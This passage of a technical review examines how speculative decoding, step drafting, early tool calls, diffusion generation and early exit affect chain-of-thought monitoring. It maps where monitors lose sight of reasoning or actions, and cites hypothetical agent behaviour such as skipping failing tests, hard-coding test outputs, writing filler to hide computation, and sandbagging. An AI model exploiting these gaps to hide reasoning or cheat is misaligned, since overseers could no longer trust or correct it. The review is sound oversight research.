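Programming errors are a more serious risk. According to *Batch speculative decoding Done right* (2025), some systems that draft for several users at once lose track of token positions and cache entries, because the target model accepts a different number of tokens for each user. This corrupts their output in ways that rounding can't explain.

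### Drafts that are good enough

Some developers give up exactness on purpose. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, use extra prediction heads as drafters. They argue that it is usually unnecessary to match the original model's distribution, and propose a rule they call typical acceptance. The software accepts a drafted token x if

p(x) > min(ε, δ · exp(−H(p)))

where p is the target's distribution, and ε and δ are thresholds set by the operator. H is the entropy of p, which is zero when the target is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The less certain the target is, the lower the bar can fall. The drafter's own probability for x doesn't appear in the rule, so nothing corrects for a drafter that proposes x too often.

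For example, suppose an agent has found a failing test and its CoT has reached the words "I will". The target would most likely continue with "fix", but the drafter prefers "skip". With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.3, which are within the range that Cai and colleagues tried, the bar is 0.09 and all three words pass:

| Next word | Target | Drafter | Output, exact rule | Output, typical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
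| fix | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| report | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| skip | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The chance of "skip" has risen from 10 to 60 percent, and the target then continues from that word as if it had chosen it. (The example assumes that the drafter samples one token. Medusa proposes several of its heads' top guesses, and the target picks the first token of each round, so real figures would differ.)

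The threshold excludes tokens to which the target model gives very low probability, but it can still let through unlikely sequences because it is applied to each token separately. If the same choice came up five times, sampling from the target alone would produce "skip" all five times in one run out of 100,000, compared with almost 8 percent of runs under typical acceptance.

Yin and colleagues proved that this tradeoff between accuracy and speed has a fixed rate. For a single token, the chance of rejection plus the smallest possible shift in the output distribution equals the distance between drafter and target, provided the software accepts drafts at least as often as the exact rule would. In the example, that distance is 0.5. The exact rule rejects half of all drafts and leaves the output distribution unchanged. A rule that accepted "skip" half the time and otherwise replaced it with "fix"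 would reject 30 percent of drafts and shift 20 percentage points of probability. Typical acceptance rejects no drafts and shifts 50 percentage points.

Another approach, *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025), trains a linear classifier to accept good text that exact checking rejects merely because the target would have worded it differently. Under exact checking, Llama-3.1-405B accepted only about two tokens of GPT-4o's drafts before the first rejection. The classifier uses the target's top-layer hidden states and was trained on 500 questions with correct and incorrect answers. The software accepts a token if it passes either the classifier or the standard rule. With Llama-3.1-8B as the drafter, the average number of accepted tokens rose from 6.3 to 19.7, and accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

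But the classifier depends on its training examples. When these included no programming examples, the system's score on the HumanEval programming tasks fell from 86.6 to 80.4 percent. The drafter alone scored 71.3 percent. A cruder rule, which accepts any token among the target's five most likely, scored hardly better than the drafter. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the mathematical guarantee.

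This judge is a probe in the sense used for activation monitoring, but it detects factual and logical errors. It was not trained to detect deception or an intention to cheat, so it could accept a drafted sentence that is correct but dishonest. Kadadekar looked for published comparisons of safety rates with and without drafting and found only one, for a method designed to change those rates. The papers on Medusa and Judge Decoding report no such comparison. An operator who relaxes the acceptance rule should therefore remeasure the monitor's error rates with the relaxed rule in use.

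### Who wrote the chain of thought?

Speculation can also work on whole steps of reasoning. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SpecReason*, start from the observation that a CoT contains many easy steps, such as routine arithmetic, whose exact wording doesn't matter. Their system works as follows:

1. A small reasoning model writes the next step, usually a sentence or a short piece of logic.
2. The large model reads the step and rates its usefulness from 0 to 9. This takes one pass over about 70 new tokens, roughly as long as writing one or two.
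3. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 7, the step becomes part of the CoT. Otherwise the large model writes the step itself.

Pan and colleagues paired two large models of 32 billion parameters with two small ones of 1.5 billion. Depending on the models and the test, the small model wrote between 36.5 and 80 percent of the steps, and the system was 1.4 to 3 times as fast as the large model alone.

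The combination was also 0.4 to 9 percentage points more accurate, but this doesn't mean its reasoning was better. All systems had to finish within 8,192 tokens, and the small models use fewer tokens, so the combination reached the limit less often. On AIME, a mathematics competition, one pair's advantage fell from 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 4.7 points with 8,192.

The threshold matters much more. For QwQ-32B with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on part of each test:

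| Test | Accuracy, threshold 3 | Accuracy, threshold 7 | Time, threshold 3 | Time, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (MATH) | 59.4% | 63.7% | 36 s | 69 s |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 22.3% | 39.3% | 109 s | 262 s |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.1% | 50.7% | 73 s | 223 s |

A lenient threshold thus lets the small model's mistakes into the reasoning, and presumably its other habits too.

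Anyone who monitors such a system reads text from two models. The text is still useful because both models build on the accepted steps, so a plan to cheat that appears there may well be carried out. But it is much weaker evidence about the large model than an ordinary CoT, where the large model would have to write out its working to cheat on a hard task. Here, the large model contributes only a single digit to each accepted step. It could in principle steer the reasoning by selectively rejecting steps, though each decision to accept or reject conveys at most one bit, and nobody seems to have tested whether models do this.

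The large model's scores are not a safety check either. Pan and colleagues found that they agreed well with the scores of a model trained to grade steps in mathematics, especially on poor steps, which shows that the large model can spot bad mathematics. But a step such as "the tests only look at the output, so I can hard-code it" might still earn a high score for usefulness. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) also criticises this kind of checking, because language models can be biased and unreliable judges. It proposes comparing the two models' reasoning through the target's internal states instead.

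Gould and colleagues found that smaller models can do less reasoning without writing it down, so one possible benefit is that a small model's written steps hide less reasoning than a large model's would. Whether this makes up for the lost view of the large model would depend on which of the two an operator distrusts.

Other systems divide the work differently:

- In *Speculative Thinking* (2025), the small model does the main reasoning and the large one takes over briefly, for example when the small model starts to reflect on its work.
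- *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) calls the large model only when a drafted step scores too low on automatic measures of confidence and of grounding in the input.
- *ConfSpec* (2026) has the large model write its own version of each step, then asks the small model whether the two match. The large model decides only when the small one is unsure.
- *Vanguard* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work from screenshots, where each step includes an action. In the versions where the large model grades the drafts, it reads every step but writes only those it rejects, so the small model can choose what the agent does.

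In ConfSpec, the large model's own reasoning exists as text even where the small model's version goes into the CoT. A monitor can compare the two if the operator keeps both.

### Acting before the check

Even when speculative decoding is exact, its guarantee covers only committed text. If an interface showed drafts before the target model had checked them, the user could see text that is later removed, and a monitor reading only the final transcript would miss it. *LLM-42* (2026), which uses drafting and checking to remove rounding differences, avoids this by releasing tokens only after verification.

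Speculation is riskier with tools, because a drafted action can affect the outside world. Agents often wait for a search or a program to finish, so developers try to start the tool early. In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a small model predicts which tool the main model will call, and the software runs it immediately and stores the result. If the main model then makes the same call, the result is ready or already on its way. Otherwise, the software never adds the result to the main model's history.

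*Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) examines tool calls that turn out to be unnecessary. Even a harmless search can disclose something private, because the query reaches the outside service as soon as the software sends it, and discarding the answer doesn't undo the disclosure.

A call that changes something can do more damage. *SPECMEM* (2026) gives the examples of transferring money and deleting a database table, where the check rejects the call only after the harm is done. It requires developers to label every tool as safe or unsafe to run early. The software may draft a call to an unsafe tool but must wait for confirmation before running it. A high confidence score isn't enough, since a confident guess can still be wrong.

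*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows an early call if it only reads information, if repeating it with the right input would overwrite the mistake, or if the software can hold back its effects until the check is complete. Sending an email and charging a card meet none of these conditions. *Speculative Actions* (2025) is a little more permissive and also accepts repairs made afterward, such as a refund. *AOSpec* (2026) makes early calls only when it can isolate their effects in a sandbox, a separate copy of the agent's environment that the software can restore if the guess was wrong.

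These rules prevent accidents but can leave a gap in oversight. A monitor that reviews only the calls confirmed by the main model is too late to block any that are already running, and it misses the abandoned ones. To stop a dangerous call, the monitor must act before the software launches the tool, whichever model proposed the call.

### What a log must record

With exact speculative decoding and no early tool calls, a reviewer needs the committed text, the tool results and the system's settings. Kadadekar's template for reporting safety tests covers most of those settings, including both models, the acceptance rule, the temperature, the serving software and the hardware. Relaxed acceptance, drafted reasoning and early actions require more. To reconstruct a run, a reviewer would need:

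- the committed tokens themselves, since a rerun may produce different ones, and the exact thresholds in force
- for every reasoning step, which model wrote it, what score it received and from which judge, and any version that the system discarded
- for every tool call, which model proposed it, its arguments and result, and the times at which the software launched it and then confirmed or abandoned it
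- any effect that the software reversed, and whether the reversal succeeded
- the time at which a user or an outside service first received each piece of text

Some systems already keep part of this information. *VST* (2026), in which agents search for investment signals, records a transaction number and whether each speculative result was committed. *TomasuLLM* (2026) saves a snapshot of the input to each early tool call and a trace of what happened. To compare software test results, it removes details such as how long the tests took. That makes sense for deciding whether a guess was right, but a reviewer also needs the original times to tell whether an action ran before its approval.

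## What if the model commits several tokens in one pass?

A model can also output several tokens at once without checking them afterwards. This speed-up is not lossless, so the text may change. It also makes the order in which reasoning appears a less reliable guide to the order in which the model worked it out.

### Words chosen side by side

Tokens chosen in parallel can fail to fit together, as in DFlash's drafts, but here no target model rejects the mismatch. Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, give the example of a zookeeper who feeds either a panda bamboo or a lion meat. After "The zookeeper fed the", an accurate model gives "panda" and "lion" 50 percent each, and for the word after that, "bamboo" and "meat" 50 percent each. The software can draw the two words in either of two ways:

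One at a time: p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁)

Both at once: p(x₁) · p(x₂)

The second formula treats the tokens as independent, so half the time the panda gets meat or the lion gets bamboo. Mehra and colleagues had to make the same assumption to calculate multi-token predictions from an ordinary model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues train the model to avoid such mismatches. The model reads a text followed by a row of blanks and predicts a token for each position. A frozen copy of the original model then reads these predictions in order and outputs its own most probable token at each point. After "lion" that token is "meat", so training discourages "lion bamboo". During generation, the software takes the most probable token at each position instead of sampling. Later blanks can attend to earlier ones, so the activations for the second word can reflect which first word the model is about to produce, before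 either token exists.

The software keeps only the leading predictions that exceed a confidence threshold. With the threshold at 90 percent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced more than three tokens per pass on GSM8K and lost less than 3 percent in accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 7 percent at about the same speed. The training deliberately makes the model more certain of its predictions, so its text is likely to vary less than the original model's. Error rates measured for a monitor on the original's text may therefore no longer apply. The model could check its predictions in the next pass, which would make the method lossless but reduce the speedup.

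### Counting the passes

The hypothetical 32-layer model from earlier needs a chain of 2.56 million dependent steps to write 1,000 tokens one at a time. At four tokens per pass, it needs only 250 passes, and the chain shrinks to 640,000 steps. In general, for n tokens at k per pass,

longest chain ≈ (n / k) · D

where D is the depth of one pass. The opaque serial depth stays at D as long as only tokens carry information from one pass to the next. This holds for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' design, because the software deletes the blanks' keys and values from the KV cache after each pass and the model processes the committed tokens afresh. The model can do less reasoning in sequence for each token it writes, and no more of it between readable points.

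However, the count doesn't show which written steps the model used. Suppose a CoT contains "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 + 5 = 89". A model that writes one token at a time can read the 84 before it calculates 89. If both numbers come from the same pass, the 89 cannot depend on the written 84, so the model must have worked out 84 in its activations or reached 89 some other way. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, since a model that is confident in 89 before it can read 84 has already found the answer without the written step. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning must pass through the text still applies from one pass to the next, but not to tokens written in the same pass.

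### How DiffusionGemma fills a canvas

Diffusion language models generate much larger blocks by revising a draft over several passes. Many start from a block of blanks, predict every position, keep the most confident predictions and predict the rest again. *SetCommit* (2026) criticises this selection rule because it judges each position alone, so the model may commit a cluster of tokens that still depend on undecided neighbours.

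DiffusionGemma, which Google released with open weights in June 2026, is a converted version of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how it writes 256 tokens at a time on a "canvas":

1. The model reads the prompt and any earlier output, and stores their keys and values in the KV cache.
2. The software fills the canvas with random tokens.
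3. The model runs over the whole canvas and predicts a distribution for every position. Attention works in both directions, so later positions can influence earlier ones.
4. The software draws a candidate token at each position independently. Starting with the most certain, it accepts candidates for as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to at most 0.1. It replaces all the others with new random tokens.
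5. The model and the software repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions are almost certain and have stopped changing. This takes about 12 passes on average, with a limit of 48.
6. The model adds the finished canvas to the KV cache, where it stays fixed, and starts the next one.

Step 4 deals with the zookeeper problem. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69. If the rest of the sentence is settled, the software accepts, say, "panda", which takes the total entropy over 0.1, and puts a random token in the position for the food. In the next pass, the model can read "panda" and predict "bamboo".

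Because undecided positions hold random tokens, the canvas alone would lose what the model has worked out about them. A second channel preserves it. For each position i, the software calculates a self-conditioning vector,

sᵢ = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · E(v)

which is the average of all the token embeddings E(v), weighted by their predicted probabilities. If "panda" and "lion" are equally likely, the vector lies halfway between them. A small feedforward network transforms it, and the model adds the result to that position's embedding in the next pass. Each step therefore passes 256 tokens and 256 vectors to the next, and a person can read only the tokens directly.

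*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded which tokens the software accepted in 600 responses. For mathematics, code and open-ended questions, the software accepted an average of 13 to 26 tokens per step. Earlier positions tended to settle first, except in JSON, a rigid data format, where position made almost no difference. The software later withdrew accepted tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 responses had no withdrawals.

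DiffusionGemma can also generate one token at a time with the same weights, so its two modes show what parallel generation costs. The scores are percentages, and all three columns allow written reasoning:

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
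| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Average tokens per response | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 (with drafting) |

In diffusion mode the model produced 19.74 tokens per pass, so an average response took about 200 passes instead of 5,184. The large loss in competition mathematics would be expected if those problems need a long chain of dependent steps, although the responses were also shorter. They were shorter partly because of the last stage of training, a form of reinforcement learning that also reduces the number of passes. That stage cut the length of responses almost in half, so a CoT monitor has less text to read.

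### Is the state between steps readable?

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, also from Google DeepMind, calculated opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens, using the same kind of automatic calculator as Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The result depends almost entirely on whether the state between steps counts as readable:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
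|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable state | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable state, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. If the bound is proportional to the number of steps, the usual depth is about 160,000 to 210,000, roughly 8 to 10 times Gemma's. The ratios are approximate because the calculator overstates the depth of mixture-of-experts models by counting a sorting operation that only rearranges tokens for efficiency.

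Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream have the depth of a single pass, because they carry only tokens and blanks from step to step. DiffusionGemma also carries over blends of word vectors, which the definition counts as opaque. Engels and colleagues instead tested whether the vectors contain anything that a short list of tokens would leave out.

They changed the vectors at every step and position. One version kept only the eight most probable tokens, and another kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent. Both spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased any information in how it had been distributed. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks under either restriction, so it doesn't need the long tail of unlikely tokens for these tasks.

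This is good evidence against a large hidden channel, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, so two vectors with the same eight candidates could still differ. Average benchmark scores could also hide particular problems where the restriction hurts performance, and Engels and colleagues list searching for them as future work.

They also compared the remaining tokens at each of the 48 steps with the finished text, using 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A token counted as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or up to ten positions away, or was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token in embedding space. With the 3 percent threshold, more than 85 percent of tokens were explained even in the first steps. The eight-token version contained many unexplained tokens, especially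 in late steps, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

The matching rule is loose, but not loose enough to explain the result. It accepts about 1,070 tokens at each position, or 0.4 percent of the 262,000-token vocabulary, although common words such as "the" would match by accident much more often. Most of the intermediate state therefore seems to consist of guesses at the final text. The unexplained tokens matter most for monitoring, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that calling the state readable could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

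### Can a monitor still use the written reasoning?

Engels and colleagues then ran the public part of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. The monitor read the complete response, including the CoT but not the intermediate drafts. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, measured by the true positive rate times the true negative rate. It wrote shorter CoTs on every test, which would normally make monitoring harder, so its text may be more informative for its length than the comparison suggests.

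However, the tests provide little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Engels and colleagues had to leave out six of the twelve datasets. They left out five because at least one model's behaviour hardly responded to the change that the test relies on. One of these five checks whether a model deliberately fails questions under threat of deletion. They left out the sixth, which checks whether a model lies about having read a missing chart, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The remaining datasets mostly test whether a monitor can tell that a hint or a user's opinion changed an answer, or find the theorem that a solution needed.

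The responses were also long enough to fill many canvases. Each finished canvas is ordinary text that the next one builds on, so over a long response DiffusionGemma works much like a standard model. Monitorability within a single canvas, which holds roughly 190 English words, remains untested. This could matter a great deal for an agent, because a short note and the tool call it seems to justify could fit on one canvas, and the model could settle on the call before the note.

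A cleaner test would run DiffusionGemma in both modes on the same tasks, with responses short enough for one canvas. The weights would be identical, so any difference in monitorability would come from how the model generated the text.

### Drafts that leave no trace

Google DeepMind gave Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma the problem 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and asked for the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, and then gave −25 as a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 as it filled in the working further down the canvas. Its final text gives the right answer followed by the right working, and contains neither of the earlier guesses.

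In DiffusionGemma, unlike in a standard model, reasoning that appears after an answer can have produced that answer. But the model could also settle on an answer in the first step and then fill in a plausible justification. The finished text might be identical in both cases, though the drafts would show whether the reasoning or the answer came first.

A draft can also contain a step that the final text omits. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like series, in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". When the model succeeded, it often wrote the digit 3 first, worked out the following numbers, and then changed the 3 to "Gold". From this order, they conclude that the 3 was an intermediate step in the reasoning. Such cases don't establish how often this happens.

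They also saw the model hold two versions of a sentence at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. This seemed to involve only the spacing of the words, and they found no convincing case of the model holding two sequences with quite different meanings.

### What to give the monitor

These examples are a good reason to record the drafts, but nobody seems to have tested whether a CoT monitor catches more misbehaviour when it reads them. The closest evidence comes from classifiers trained on diffusion models' intermediate states. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts in four diffusion models. On most of the models, probes that used the hidden states from all steps did better than those that used only the last step. *DynHD* (2026) reports that signs of hallucination, meaning invented facts, are spread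 over the whole process.

A simple confidence score is less dependable. In Asaria and colleagues' tests, DiffusionGemma's confidence when it accepted tokens helped predict whether its answer to a mathematics problem was right, with an AUROC of 0.75. For factual questions, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

A monitor given every draft would have to process far more text than the final output. A canvas that takes 12 steps has 11 intermediate states, and eight candidates at each of 256 positions add up to 22,528 tokens, or 88 for every token of output. A 3 percent threshold shortens the list considerably, and Engels and colleagues suggest also removing tokens that match or resemble the final text, which leaves only the candidates it doesn't reflect. But removing those tokens would discard evidence of order, such as an answer that appeared before its justification, so the monitor should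 also receive the step at which each final token settled.

Monitoring could use even less compute with a design like Liu and colleagues', in which a lightweight probe checks every case and passes it to a stronger probe if too many steps fall close to the line between harmless and harmful. An operator could always send the final text to the CoT monitor and add the filtered drafts when a probe's result is uncertain or an agent is about to take a risky action.

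Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace a CoT, and expect them to work less well on larger models. They also expect diffusion drafts to be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning, particularly after heavy reinforcement learning. As a safeguard, they consider limiting how many tokens a model may produce per pass. They think a sentence at a time would be fine but 10,000 tokens would be concerning, and DiffusionGemma's 256 falls between the two. A tight limit could, however, encourage a model to pack hidden information into the few tokens it is allowed.

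The software has to save the drafts as the model produces them, whatever the monitor reads in real time. Each canvas starts from new random tokens, so a rerun may give different drafts even if the final text is the same.

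## Does early exit hide reasoning or push it into the text?

Early exit removes computation instead of moving it, so a model that skips its upper layers for a token can do less unwritten reasoning about that token. One research project trains models to exit early in the hope that they will write down more of their reasoning. So far, its models skip too few layers to make much difference. Skipping layers also causes problems for probes that read the late layers.

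### Leaving the stack early

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed an early version of the method, known as CALM. For each new token:

1. The model runs its first layer as usual.
2. The software multiplies the resulting hidden state by an output matrix and applies softmax, which ordinarily happens only at the top. (Researchers who use this readout to study a model call it the logit lens.)
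3. The software computes a confidence score, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the software outputs the likeliest token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the model runs one more layer, and the software returns to step 2.

If a token exits at layer 20, the KV cache has no keys and values for it at layer 30, but a later token that reaches layer 30 needs them. CALM copies the exit layer's hidden state to every skipped layer, which uses it to compute only keys and values.

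This approximation can work well. In one test, Schuster and colleagues let an eight-layer decoder exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the top layer's. It summarised news articles using an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the summaries' overlap with reference texts fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. A real system can't use the top layer's prediction to decide when to exit, but CALM still made generation up to about three times as fast by using confidence scores.

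CALM also lets an operator limit how far the output may differ from the full model's, and picks a threshold that meets the limit with 95 percent confidence. However, the limit applies to the average over many prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that early exit will preserve the rare sentence a monitor is meant to detect.

Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, describe three other remedies for the missing cache entries:

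- The software can run the skipped layers when a later token needs them. This saves little time on long texts, and it also restores the hidden computation, because later tokens can read what those layers produce. *FlexEE* (2026) uses a related method, which saves the exit layer's hidden state and processes it together with the next token.
- The software can require each token to exit no later than the one before, so that no token needs a missing entry. This rules out many good exits.
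- Later tokens can ignore positions with missing entries, which lowers the quality of the text.

Shen and Zou's own system sends an exiting token through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which fill the cache as they run. It made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. But because the token still passes through a version of every layer, this kind of exit hardly reduces how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

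### How much hidden computation disappears

The hypothetical 32-layer model from earlier performs 80 dependent steps per layer, or 2,560 for each token. If a token exits after layer 20 and the software copies its state to the remaining layers, the model has only 1,600 steps to choose that token. The model also can't use those remaining layers to store information that might help with later tokens.

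But opaque serial depth is a maximum, so it stays at 2,560 as long as any token may use all 32 layers. A model could write most of a sentence with shallow passes and still use its full depth at the word where it decides what to do. Early exit therefore gives a weaker assurance than a model with fewer layers would.

Newer models also offer fewer opportunities to exit early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave the software an exact measure of how closely each layer's prediction matched the top layer's, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers, but Llama 3 8B only 0.2 percent and Qwen3-8B only 0.1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could skip the most, at 7.3 percent. The models had not been trained for early exit, and Wei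 and colleagues expect that dense models above 20 billion parameters could skip more layers.

Training can let a model skip many more layers. FlexiDepth, an add-on for Llama 3 8B, learns which layers each token can skip and skips 8 of 32 on average. A token can skip a middle layer and continue with the next one, so this isn't strictly early exit. In a standard program, FlexiDepth ran 15 to 21 percent slower than the original model, because chips work best when all tokens take the same path. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) solved this by grouping tokens that skip the same layer. On a server close to capacity, this reduced the average time per request by 37 percent on school mathematics and 14 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

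### Exits that the full model checks

An early exit is final if its token goes straight into the output, which can make the text differ from what the full model would have written. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) looked at what each layer of a Llama model predicted as the model wrote a line of code. For one token, the top prediction was "range" from layer 7, something else between layers 22 and 26, and then "range" again. A final exit at layer 24 would have output a different token and so produced a different program.

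LayerSkip trains a model for early exits by randomly skipping layers, later ones more often, and by teaching the intermediate layers to predict tokens too. Even with this training, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters solved only 2 percent of GSM8K problems when it exited halfway without running the remaining layers, compared with 12 percent at full depth.

Elhoushi and colleagues use early exits only to draft tokens. The lower layers draft several tokens and the upper layers check them all in one pass, which makes generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. With exact checking, this doesn't change the distribution of the text or how much the model can reason without writing it down. Every committed token has passed through all the layers, so a probe on a late layer still has activations to read, though they arrive slightly later. The only change comes from the early-exit training, which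 lowered Llama 3 8B's full-depth score on MMLU from 66.5 to 60.5 percent.

Only final exits, then, can push reasoning into the text.

### Training a model to write more down

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a project by Karthik, Liza and Mariia with the AI safety group Geodesic Research, proposes using early exits for safety. They argue that when the next token is easy to predict, the upper layers can work on something else, and none of that work appears in the text. They therefore want a model that uses its full depth only for tokens that need it. A smaller model would also have less spare computation, but they believe that training it to reason at length would cost far more than training a larger model of similar ability.

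*A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues, 2026), the project's later paper, describes the method in full. The method adds a small exit head at every fifth layer. Each head outputs a probability of stopping at that layer, and the software randomly decides whether to stop using that probability. After an exit, the hidden state stays frozen, and the layers above only compute keys and values from it.

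Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns where the original model could have stopped. Let Dₖ be the difference (KL divergence) between the prediction read from layer k and the final prediction. The targets are

sₖ = 2 · (1 − σ(c · Dₖ))

p(exit at layer k) = sₖ · (1 − s₁) · … · (1 − sₖ₋₁)

Here sₖ is the chance of stopping at layer k if the model gets that far, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero. If the two predictions are identical, sₖ is 1 and the model should stop. If they differ, a larger value of the constant c, called the KL factor, makes stopping less likely. For a difference of 0.5 between the predictions, the chance of stopping is 76 percent with c = 1 and 24 percent with c = 4.

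The project tried five values on a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 rated the coherence of its answers to 50 GSM8K problems from 1 to 10:

| KL factor | Coherence | Tokens that exit early | Layers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% |
| Original model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% |

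Almost half of the tokens could exit early with a moderate loss of coherence, but most of those exited near the final layer, so the model skipped few layers.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to encourage earlier exits. The reward is

R = R_task − λ · (average exit layer) − β · D_KL

where R_task rewards correct answers, λ sets the pressure to exit early, and the last term keeps the model's text close to the original's. Pavlova and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B on questions about what characters in a story know and believe. Average layer use fell from 98 to about 95 percent, and to 90 percent in some runs. Accuracy on 60 questions rose from 47 percent after the first stage to between 55 and 60 percent, above the original model's. Coherence stayed slightly below the original's.

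The higher accuracy does not show that early exit improves reasoning, because the training also rewarded correct answers on this kind of question. A run with λ set to zero would separate the two effects, but Pavlova and colleagues do not report one. The model mostly learned to skip its last layer, though it skipped more layers for very predictable tokens, such as the "-talk" in "walkie-talkie".

A 5 percent reduction in depth is unlikely to force much reasoning into the text. Gould and colleagues associate a doubling of the no-CoT horizon with 1.3 times as many layers. That figure probably overstates the effect of depth, but even if it were accurate, a model with 5 percent fewer layers would have a horizon only about 13 percent shorter, for example 2.6 minutes instead of 3.0.

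Pavlova and colleagues did not test whether the method makes the CoT easier to monitor. Karthik and colleagues had warned that a model might respond to the pressure by writing filler that looks like reasoning, to gain more computation without revealing what the computation is for. They planned to replace parts of the CoT and see whether the answer changes, and to run existing monitoring benchmarks. These tests would be more informative on a model that skips a larger share of its layers.

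### Stopping the chain of thought itself

Researchers also use "early exit" to mean ending the CoT as soon as the answer looks settled. The model writes fewer tokens, but each one still passes through all the layers. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* prompts the model for a trial answer at points where it might start a new line of thought, and ends the CoT if the model is confident in that answer. Confidence alone can be misleading because, according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers.

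*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probe trained to predict from DeepSeek-R1's activations which of four options the model will finally choose. On MMLU, stopping once the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. The probe supplies the answer, so the method needs a fixed list of options.

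Some of the text that early exit removes was poor evidence of the model's reasoning. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence was above 90 percent from the start. On the harder science questions, the probe's accuracy rose as the written reasoning progressed.

But a model can settle on an answer before it has written down everything a monitor needs. For example, it might choose an answer because a user hinted at it, and mention the hint only when it checks its work. If the software stops the CoT before then, the answer is the same but the CoT never mentions the hint. Guan and colleagues found that longer CoTs generally make misbehaviour easier to detect, which is consistent with this.

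Shorter reasoning isn't always worse for monitoring, though. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to reason more briefly, using three kinds of length pressure. A monitor reading the CoT could tell about as well as before whether a user's views or a misleading remark in a medical question had changed the answer, except when the training had shortened the CoT very heavily. In 11 of 15 settings, the CoT became less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions, mainly because those answers became less consistent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models easier to monitor on safety tests while shortening their CoTs.

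These results come from models trained to be brief, so they may not apply when software interrupts an unchanged model. A trained model can learn to mention a hint in its first few sentences, but interrupting a CoT cuts off any mention that would have come later.

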